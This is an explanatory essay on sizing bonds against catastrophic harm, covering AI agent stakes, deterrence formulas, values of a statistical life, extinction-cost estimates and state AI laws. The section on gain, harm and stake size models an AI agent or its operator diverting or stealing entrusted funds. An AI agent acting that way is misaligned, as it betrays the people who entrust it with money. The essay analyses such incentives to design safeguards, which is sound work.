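# Putting a dollar figure on civilization-scale harm when sizing bonds

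## What a bond against catastrophic harm is and which numbers it needs

A bond against catastrophic harm is a sum of money, also called a stake, that a person or company posts before starting a risky activity and forfeits if a stated harm or breach occurs. Researchers have recently designed stakes for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act on someone's behalf, for instance by trading, buying things or editing a database. These designs mostly deal with small harms. But many people close to the technology also warn of an AI-caused catastrophe, up to human extinction, as Friedman (2025) recounts in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Anyone sizing a bond against that outcome has to put a dollar figure on mass death or explain how to do without one.

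A tenant's deposit gives the tenant a reason to look after the apartment and spares the landlord the trouble of inspecting it. Liberty Street Economics' *Performance Bonds for Bankers* (2016), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, opens with this example. Bail works in a similar way. As *The Bail System* describes it, a defendant may pledge an asset and forfeit it by failing to appear for trial, or a professional bondsman may post the bond instead. Unlike a fine, a deposit or bail bond is put up before anything goes wrong. *Performance Bonds for Bankers* argues that banks should hold back part of their senior managers' pay for years because recovering money already paid out is slow and costly, especially from someone who has left.

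### How a stake works

Suppose a grain merchant gives an AI agent $1 million to trade wheat futures. An outside company, the operator, runs the agent. The merchant cannot check every order and might blame the operator for ordinary market losses. So before the first trade, the operator posts a stake of $200,000.

In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner let either the operator or a surety (a third party that guarantees the operator's obligations) put up the sum. A stake can also be something other than cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists prepaid computing time, a public audit record that the agent would spoil by misbehaving, and payment held back until someone has verified the work.

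Neither the operator nor the merchant should hold the money, because the operator could refuse to pay it and the merchant could refuse to give it back. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds under fixed rules. In their tests on a simulated database, the scheme cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone, but an ordinary escrow account on a central platform did equally well. The blockchain version is worth the extra complexity only where the parties have no platform they both trust.

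The merchant and the operator write down in advance what triggers forfeiture, which might include the agent trading anything other than wheat, placing an order above $50,000, or moving money to an account the merchant does not own. The operator forfeits nothing for a losing trade within those limits. The bonded-recourse design also requires an attempt at repair first, so that the stake pays only for the remaining damage, and signed records from which anyone can compute the payment.

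*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a dispute procedure that presumes the agent did the job properly, so it fails if nobody is watching the agent. The merchant can challenge the presumption within a fixed period by posting a matching bond, a requirement that discourages frivolous challenges. If an automatic check cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it. The ruling either releases the agent's bond or "slashes" (confiscates) it. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that when the two bonds are equal and inspection costs little, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger has a better than even chance of winning.

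The bonded-recourse design requires the posted money to cover the largest possible payment under the contract, on top of all claims still open. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude harms that nobody can cap or measure beforehand, including data leaks, irreversible transfers and effects in the physical world. An engineered pandemic would be among the excluded harms.

### Gain, harm and the size of the stake

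How large should the merchant's $200,000 have been? Take deliberate cheating first. Let g be what the operator would gain by diverting money, S the stake, and q the probability that someone detects the theft and the operator forfeits. Cheating brings in g and costs qS on average, so it does not pay when

qS > g.

If the operator could divert $40,000 with an 80% chance of detection, any stake above $50,000 deters it. If that chance is only 25%, the stake has to exceed $160,000. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets out the standard economic account of deterrence behind this calculation, in which people who care only about average outcomes commit an act when the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

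An agent with a good reputation may still need a stake, as *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows. An excellent record attracts more money, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal, and the loss may matter little if its operator can cheaply start again under a new name. Suppose that for each dollar handled, the agent can steal 30 cents, the honest fee is 2 cents, and starting over costs 3 cents, while each staked dollar costs 1 cent in forgone earnings. Leaving aside future business and the cost of doing good work, the stake in the paper's model must then exceed (30 − 2 − 3) / 0.99, or about 25 cents per dollar handled. For the grain merchant's account, that is roughly $253,000. The model assumes that theft always leads to forfeiture; if it did not, the stake would have to be larger. Honest operators also bear the 1-cent cost of each staked dollar.

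The condition qS > g does not include the harm to the victim. At 80% detection, the required stake for a $40,000 theft is $50,000, whether the merchant loses only the $40,000 or also misses a payment and loses a $40 million business as a result. Existing practice often follows this logic. A federal rule, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Amount of the bond* (1989), requires people who handle certain federal retirement money to carry a bond of at least 10% of the funds they handle. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identities, also scales its checks with the value at risk, from customer reviews for minor tasks up to validators who stake money on their verdicts.

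For plain theft this is reasonable if the gain is estimated well, and the estimate must be quite accurate if the penalty is to match the gain exactly. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell imagine an act that gains someone $1,000, but a court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount. The person commits the act and keeps $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. They also simulated a million people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. Errors of at most $1 in measuring both quantities reduced social welfare by 32% when negligent people paid back their gain, and by less than 1% when they paid for the harm. A stake well above the estimated gain avoids much of this problem, though somebody still has to choose the margin.

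Sizing a stake to deter carelessness is harder than sizing one to deter theft. Suppose the operator skips a $20,000 test. Without the test, the agent has a 1% chance of sending out a burst of faulty orders that costs other traders $10 million. With it, the chance is zero. The operator saves $20,000 and imposes an average loss of $100,000 on others. The earlier inequality still roughly applies. The gain is now the $20,000 saved, and the operator has a 1% chance of forfeiting the stake, so a stake above $2 million makes the test worth buying. But whoever sets the stake would have to know the price of that test and of every other precaution the operator could take, including ones that only the operator has thought of. They would also have to know which precautions are worth their cost, and that depends on the harm. The $20,000 test is worth buying if the accident would cost $10 million, but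 not if it would cost $500,000.

So for accidents the calculation has to include the harm, most simply by setting the stake equal to it. Another reason to include it is that the other traders never signed the contract, and the merchant has little cause to bargain for a stake that protects them. This problem is extreme in a catastrophe, since nearly all of the victims would be outsiders.

### When the injurer cannot pay

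All of this assumes that the operator can pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined parties that are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay in full the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because no one can collect more than $30,000.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The socially best choice minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm. An uninsured injurer who weighs only average costs and has assets y smaller than H will instead minimise x + p(x)y, so their choice of care doesn't depend on H.

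Suppose a firm has $1 billion and can spend $5 million on a safety measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand. If the accident would do $1 billion of harm, the measure prevents $1 million of harm on average, and the firm rightly declines to buy it. If the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the measure prevents $1 billion on average, two hundred times its cost. The firm still declines, because it can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected saving is still $1 million.

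As a result, firms skimp on care and take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Insurance does not reliably solve the problem, because a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Friedman applies the argument to AI, arguing that none of the leading companies could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. After an extinction nobody would be left to sue, and Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the courts might no longer be functioning in the very worst cases.

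A bond helps with part of this by putting money out of the firm's reach before the accident, so the firm cannot spend it or pay it out to shareholders. But a firm with $1 billion can post at most $1 billion unless someone else backs it, so a rule demanding more amounts to a ban. Shavell saw the same drawback in rules that require a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage while its expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who would have been willing to pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again warned that such rules can keep out parties who ought to take part.

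### The quantities and their scale

The size of a bond against catastrophe therefore depends on three quantities. The harm figure, H, is the dollar value put on the catastrophe if it happens. The probability of catastrophe, p, is the chance that the covered activity causes it. The available capital is how much money the firm, its insurers or a government could lose and still meet their other obligations.

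The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Present value is what a future sum is worth today. The calculation discounts the sum for each year of waiting at a fixed annual percentage called the discount rate. At 3% a year, $1 million due in a century has a present value of about $52,000.

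Expected harm, pH, is the harm figure H multiplied by its probability p. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage, which makes the expected harm $1 million. The owner might well be able to pay the $1 million but not the $10 million.

The amounts range from what a household might own to sums larger than anything in any economy. The larger reference amounts below are approximate.

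| Amount | Something of about that size |
|---|---|
| $1 million | A house in an expensive city |
| $185 million | The 2016 fine on Wells Fargo for opening unauthorized accounts (Liberty Street Economics) |
| $1 billion | A large sports stadium |
| $125 billion | Damage from Hurricane Katrina (Friedman) |
| $1 trillion | A year's output of Switzerland |
| $16 trillion | Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States (Friedman) |
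| $120 trillion | A year's output of the whole world |
| $1 quadrillion | Eight years of world output |
| $80 quadrillion | Eight billion lives at $10 million each |
| $1 quintillion | Eight thousand years of world output |

Each step from million to billion, trillion, quadrillion and quintillion multiplies the amount by a thousand. The most anyone could post is well below the quadrillion row. Even if a harm is unlikely, the expected harm may still be too large to post. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 quintillion harm is an expected harm of $1 trillion.

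## Counting people now alive at the value of a statistical life

The $80 quadrillion figure for eight billion deaths uses a round $10 million per life. Economists get values of about that size by studying how people trade money against small risks. Suppose two roofing jobs are alike except that one pays $1,420 more a year and carries an extra one-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Workers who accept that trade have a VSL of $14.2 million.

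Jobs differ in skill, location and comfort as well as danger, so researchers compare the pay of many workers and try to isolate the part that compensates for danger. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites people who earn more for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags offer similar evidence. Other researchers survey people about what they would pay for a given cut in risk. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys.

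Estimates of the value of a statistical life are rough. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This is the mean of a curve that EPA fitted to 26 estimates, ranging from $1.3 million to $30 million, from studies published between 1974 and 1991. The agency warns that the 21 estimates from wage studies may contain considerable measurement error, and that attitudes to risk may have changed since.

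### Current official values

The US Department of Transportation updates the figures in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) each year. The value for 2025 is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method has stayed the same, and the increase reflects inflation and growth in real incomes.

The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses newer evidence. OECD researchers collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and used the roughly 2,400 from 2009 to 2023. The resulting values, in 2022 dollars, are $8.5 million for the United States, $7.1 million for OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, and $2.7 million for the world. The value for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million.

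In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a value of about $26 million for people under 18, double the adult figure. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026, noting that the doubling relied on only four survey studies, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday (Federal Register, 2026). For an event that kills everyone, doubling children's value would raise the total by only about 30%, because children are roughly three in ten of the world's people.

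EPA made a more drastic change in January 2026. It stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, because it lacked confidence in the modeling, but it continued to count the costs to industry (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*). Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Hubbell and Krupnick object that EPA's cost estimates are uncertain too, and that the agency had reported the uncertainty in its health estimates for decades.

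### From one life to 8.2 billion

About 8.2 billion people are alive. Multiplying by each of the official values gives these totals:

| Value applied to everyone | Per life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation (2025 dollars) | $14.2 million | $116 quadrillion |
| EPA (2022 dollars) | $10.7 million | $88 quadrillion |
| OECD, United States (2022 dollars) | $8.5 million | $70 quadrillion |
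| OECD, member countries (2022 dollars) | $7.1 million | $58 quadrillion |
| OECD, world (2022 dollars) | $2.7 million | $22 quadrillion |

The world value is lower because poorer people pay less for safety. Economists describe this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1, which makes VSL proportional to income. World output per person is about $14,600 a year, against roughly $89,000 in the United States, so the US VSL of $14.2 million becomes about $2.3 million for the world. Multiplying that by the 8.2 billion people now alive gives roughly $19 quadrillion, or 160 years of world output.

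The elasticity is uncertain. In a country with a tenth of American income, an elasticity of 1 gives a VSL of $1.42 million, but 1.5 gives about $450,000. The OECD advises analysts to try 1.5 when they transfer values to poorer countries.

Official practice does not settle whether to scale the value of a statistical life (VSL) with income. The OECD gives each country its own value by default, but accepts a common value where countries share a policy and want similar deaths to receive similar consideration. EPA's scientific advisers supported raising the VSL as incomes grow over time, but not varying it between rich and poor people alive today.

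Scaling makes most sense when a country is spending its own money. A poor country that valued lives at $14.2 million would have to buy safety with money that its citizens would rather spend on food or schools. But with a bond, the money comes from the company that creates the danger, and the people at risk give up nothing. Scaled values would also give a company a reason to put its dangerous activities near poor people, because one American death costs as much as eight or nine deaths in low- and middle-income countries on the OECD's figures.

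Extinction would kill everyone, so there is no choice of victims. If VSL is proportional to income, valuing every life at $2.3 million produces the same $19 quadrillion total as valuing American lives at $14.2 million and Nigerian lives at far less. Someone who holds that all lives count equally can therefore still arrive at the lower total by basing the common value on average world income instead of American income.

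At $14.2 million per life, removing a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction is worth $1,420 per person, about a tenth of what the average person in the world produces in a year. Most people would probably refuse to pay that much, so $19 quadrillion is the better guide to how much of its own money the world should spend on reducing the risk. But an American company sizing a bond would value American lives at $14.2 million each, and it is hard to see why it should value other lives at less.

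### Nobody can pay $14 million

Both totals are far larger than all the wealth in the world, which suggests a problem with the calculation. EPA describes its VSL as a value for marginal changes in relatively small risks. If a roofer wants $1,420 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, that does not show what the roofer would pay to escape certain death, and hardly anyone has $14.2 million.

Consider someone with $3 million to spend over the rest of their life. Assume, as economists often do, that each extra dollar matters less the more one has; specifically, let the well-being from spending c be a constant minus 1/c. Assume too that the person cares nothing for money left behind at death. If W is their $3 million and r is a risk of death, the most they would pay to remove the risk is

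r × VSL / (1 + r × VSL / W).

For small r the denominator is almost 1, so the answer is almost exactly r × VSL. As r grows, the payment falls further and further behind:

| Risk removed | r × VSL | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,419 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | about $14,100 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | about $136,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | about $960,000 |
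| Certain death | $14.2 million | about $2.5 million |

In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) cites a similar result from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who found that the value of life is constant only for risks below roughly one in 1,000. The objection is therefore right about large risks, since no group of people would or could pay $116 quadrillion to avoid extinction.

But bonds usually cover activities that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If an AI system adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, each person alive faces an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. At the American VSL, each would pay $14.20 to remove that risk, and together they would pay $116 billion. This is an ordinary use of the VSL. The $116 quadrillion figure serves only to give the right expected harm when multiplied by a small probability.

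Multiplying the VSL by the probability of death overstates willingness to pay by about 5% when that probability is 1%, and by nearly half when it is 10%. If 50 companies each create a 1% chance of extinction, each bond looks acceptable on its own, but together they cover a risk of about 40%, far outside the range where the VSL works.

Even for tiny risks, the VSL may also be a poor fit for extinction, because a roofer's family and country survive the roofer's death but would not survive an extinction. EPA lists whether a risk is ordinary or catastrophic among the features that affect how people perceive it, but researchers have not agreed on how to adjust the VSL for most such features. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, because EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended one for cancer. The OECD advises against adjusting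 for the cause of death.

### Posner's discount for very small risks

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner instead used a lower value of life when the risk was very small. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), he put the cost of human extinction caused by a large asteroid at $600 trillion. According to Parson's review of the book, Posner took the six billion people then alive, doubled the number as a rough allowance for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. For a smaller asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, a quarter of the population, he used $2 million per life and got $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction.

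Posner divided the value of life by a hundred whenever the probability of death was below one in a million. He argued that studies of risky choices do not cover such small risks, and that people tend to ignore such risks. Parson replies that people often overestimate small risks if they find them dreadful or uncontrollable. The lack of data on tiny risks is also not evidence that people value their lives less when facing them.

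Posner's rule would be especially bad for sizing bonds, because expected harm already includes the probability and the rule counts it again. If a company cut its risk from just above one in a million to just below, its calculated expected harm would fall a hundredfold although people were hardly any safer. Parson estimates that a conventional value of life would raise the $600 trillion by a factor of 40 to 100, depending on how one treats differences in wealth between countries. That gives a range of $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion, which falls between the two totals for today's population.

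Posner's best-known figure is the $1 quadrillion cost of a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, for a total of $700 trillion, and added $300 trillion. Parson describes the addition as an allowance for collateral harms, while *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report of a talk by Posner, describes it as an allowance for pain and suffering. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on prevention, which is two millionths of $1 quadrillion. Posner concluded that this was too little if the annual probability of such an attack was higher than two in a million.

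Parson finds this test too crude because whether to spend more depends on how much safety the next dollar buys. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the outcome.

### How much prevention is worth buying

Shulman and Thornley estimate the benefit of additional spending to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as those that kill at least five billion people. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these measures would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

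Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At a deliberately low $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the whole benefit arrives ten years later and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a 0.5-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is more realistic. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

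The calculation counts only Americans. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth more than $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley see this as a political advantage, because voters who care little about the distant future could still support the spending. The weak point is the 0.1-point figure, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive from data.

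The economist Charles Jones asks how large such spending should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a single representative person who divides income between consumption and prevention. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives, and prevention improves the odds. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of their life. The best division is the one at which the last dollar of prevention adds as much expected well-being as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

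m / (1 − m) = η × δ × v,

where m is the share of income that goes to prevention, δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when prevention spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 1% as the risk and 0.01 as a cautious value for η. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the person should spend about 1.8% of income on prevention. For the United States that would be roughly $550 billion a year.

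Jones's fuller version assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. With these baseline values, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommended annual spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

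He then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between zero and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and prevention did little. These results include no value for future generations.

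Converting to dollars casts doubt on these shares. In the model's baseline case, spending a year's income ($56,000 per person) lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth $18,750, a third of its cost. The problem seems to be a mismatch in units. The model counts the benefit of ten years of prevention spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces optimal spending in the baseline case to zero and the earlier 1.8% to about 0.18%. The simulations share the same setup, so their average is probably much too high as well.

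Jones's broader argument can still hold after this correction if the risk is larger. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same year's income would buy safety worth about $94,000 per person. Prevention may also be much cheaper than he assumes. Shulman and Thornley's measures remove 0.1 points of risk for $400 billion, while Jones's baseline removes 0.25 points for a year of American output, or roughly $30 trillion, so Shulman and Thornley expect about 30 times as much safety per dollar. This difference affects the result far more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

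A bond partly avoids that disagreement, because a company with enough money at stake would have its own reasons to find out which precautions were cheap.

### What governments have paid to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) questions the value of life in Jones's model. She points out that Jones has to assume that the cost of losing everyone is exactly the sum of the costs of losing each person separately. She compares this assumption with American spending on asteroid defense, where one country's money also protects everyone.

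Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion, a generous figure, and halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country. This lowers the ten-year risk by about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that is about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. Europe spends about half as much per person, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

The $750,000 depends on some rough assumptions. The risk estimate Chevalier uses includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but her calculation treats every strike as killing all Americans. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million. But those asteroids threaten everyone, and spread across the world's population, the same spending is about $50,000 per life, which happens to match Posner's figure.

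Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may leave others to pay. These last two explanations seem more likely, given that only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. If they are right, low spending is evidence that governments handle shared risks badly, and a regulator should not base the size of a bond on it.

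### The thresholds in California and New York law

Two American states define catastrophic AI risk using both a casualty count and a dollar amount. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), has them too.

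Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, somewhat above the Department of Transportation's value. At $20 million each, the total for everyone alive would be $164 quadrillion.

The history of the two laws is evidence against reading them this way. An earlier draft of SB 53, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people and the same $1 billion. New York's legislature first passed a version with 100 or more people and at least $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both states later halved the number of people and kept the $1 billion figure. That doubled the implied price of a life from $10 million to $20 million, but nothing suggests that legislators had changed their minds about what a life is worth.

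The definitions also count a serious injury the same as a death, and meeting either threshold is enough. A legislature can decide that 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage each deserve attention without thinking them equally bad. The penalties aren't tied to either number. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million when it amended the law. The definitions also have no upper tier, so an accident that kills 51 people falls in the same category as one that kills 8.2 billion.

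## Counting lost output and wealth

The property-damage threshold in the California and New York laws is based on a different measure of harm, the wealth and output that people lose. Under this measure, a death counts only as the loss of the work the person would have done.

This approach suits a bond because a bond pays money, which can rebuild a warehouse or replace six months of lost sales but cannot bring back the dead. Insurers and courts routinely measure such losses from invoices, tax returns and repair estimates, so a panel ruling on a forfeiture would have records to check. The approach also avoids having to price a life or decide whether a Nigerian's life should be priced lower than an American's. Governments are unlikely to stop measuring national income, whereas EPA could stop valuing the deaths that its air rules prevent. The totals are also in the trillions of dollars instead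 of quadrillions, which is closer to what somebody could post.

American courts, however, generally refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses when an accident hasn't injured them or damaged their property. If a factory fire closes a street, the restaurant across the road usually can't sue for lost business. Much of the lost output in a large catastrophe would be of this kind, so a bond meant to cover it would need terms that explicitly include such losses.

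### A year's income and a stock of assets

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. World GDP will pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts. The World Bank's figure for 2025, listed in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, was $118 trillion.

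Wealth is what people own minus what they owe. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the world's wealth totaled $600 trillion in 2025, of which households held $570 trillion. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) counts about $518 trillion of personal wealth in 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's total. That implies roughly $560 trillion worldwide, which is close to McKinsey's household figure.

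McKinsey also reports a "global balance sheet" of nearly $1.8 quadrillion, which would be a poor measure of harm because it counts some things several times. A mortgaged house appears once as a house, again as the bank's claim on the borrower, and again as the deposits that fund the loan.

Adding lost output to lost wealth can cause a similar error. Suppose a bakery is worth $1 million because it earns its owner about $80,000 a year. If a fire destroys it for good, the loss can be measured as $1 million of wealth or as all the future payments of $80,000, but adding the two counts the same loss twice. Output and wealth can also move in opposite directions. If the owner rebuilds instead, the builders' work adds to GDP, although the fire has made the owner poorer.

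Wealth can also fall without any physical damage. Household wealth grew by $40 trillion in 2025, and McKinsey attributes only 20% of the growth to new investment. Most of the rest came from higher prices for assets people already owned. A stock market crash could reverse such gains without damaging any factories, so a fall in asset prices is a poor measure of what a catastrophe has destroyed.

If a catastrophe destroyed everything people own, the harm figure would be $600 trillion. That is a little under five years of world output, or about $73,000 per person. Valuing each person alive at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, gives a total more than 190 times as large. The wealth figure leaves out people's ability to work and everything they value about being alive.

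### Output lost over five years

Insurers and risk modelers often describe a disaster by the output it would cost over several years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, define "5-year GDP at risk" as the cumulative shortfall in GDP against a baseline forecast. If B is the output that forecasters expected in a given year and A is the output in the disaster scenario, the loss is

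(B₁ − A₁) + (B₂ − A₂) + … + (B₅ − A₅).

Suppose the baseline is a constant $128 trillion a year, and a disaster cuts output by 5% in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on down to 1% in the fifth. The shortfalls add up to 15% of a year's output, or about $19 trillion.

In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts a major financial payments system. They estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of output over five years, an average across three levels of severity with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. A year later Lloyd's estimated the loss from a hypothetical pandemic at $13.6 trillion. Trout and colleagues expect that if AI catastrophes resemble large cyberattacks, many plausible ones would cost North America and Europe trillions of dollars over five years.

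Such figures depend heavily on the baseline, which nobody can observe. If forecasters overestimate annual growth by one percentage point, output falls short of the forecast by about 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 5% in the fifth. Over five years this also adds up to 15% of a year's output, or $19 trillion, without any disaster. A multi-year loss estimate can therefore help set a bond's size in advance, but a contract that paid out on the measured shortfall would invite disputes over the baseline.

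### The $16 trillion estimate for Covid

The dollar figure for Covid's harm depends heavily on whether one counts deaths or only lost output. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) cites an IMF projection of $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024 and a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million per life, those deaths alone come to about $40 trillion, nearly three times the lost output.

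The $16 trillion that Friedman uses as a yardstick for an AI catastrophe covers only the United States, yet it is larger than the IMF's figure for the world. It comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, who added several kinds of loss together:

| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | 47% |
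| Premature deaths | $4.4 trillion | 27% |
| Lasting damage to survivors' health | $2.6 trillion | 16% |
| Depression and anxiety | $1.6 trillion | 10% |

The output figure was a forecast for the following decade. Cutler and Summers assumed that 625,000 Americans would die and valued each life at $7 million. A company that had to pay only for lost output would owe less than half of the $16 trillion.

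Both numbers are out of date. American output recovered much faster than forecasters expected in 2020, while the death toll reached about 1.2 million. At the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, those deaths come to $17 trillion, more than the original total for all losses.

People who cite the total can easily lose track of what it includes. *Direct Detection of Glycated Human Serum Albumin and Hyperglycosylated IgG3 in Serum*, a paper on a blood test for severe Covid, describes the $16 trillion as a financial cost equal to about 90% of a year's American GDP. It then applies the same 90% to world GDP and gets $76 trillion, more than five times the IMF's estimate of lost output.

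Lost output also doesn't always rise with deaths. Much of it came from people staying home and governments closing businesses, which saved lives. A pandemic that the world worked hard to contain could therefore reduce output more than an equally dangerous one that it let spread, even if the second killed many more people.

### The September 11 attacks

Most of the economic loss from a terrorist attack or an accident can also come from how people react. Trout and colleagues report an estimate of about $150 billion, in 2026 dollars, for the direct losses and lost output from the September 11 attacks. Loss of life accounts for $14 billion and property for $42 billion, leaving about $94 billion, or more than 60%. They attribute most of the losses to a "fear factor" that changed how consumers behaved.

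The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so $14 billion works out to less than $5 million per death. Using the Department of Transportation's value per death would triple the total to about $42 billion, the same as the property damage. The indirect losses would still be larger than those two losses combined.

Insurers made matters worse by raising property premiums and excluding terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders often needed coverage to satisfy their lenders, so planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues think the damage could have been considerably greater if the federal government had not stepped in.

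It seems right to count the output and wealth lost because of the September 11 attacks, since those losses would not have happened otherwise. But their size depended on the decisions of insurers, governments and frightened consumers. Someone posting a bond can't control such decisions, and they could make two identical accidents do very different amounts of harm. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce GDP by several trillion dollars. Even $3 trillion would be 30 times the direct damage, whereas the total for September 11 was less than three times the loss of life and property. Their worst case may be possible, but September 11 alone does not support so large a multiple.

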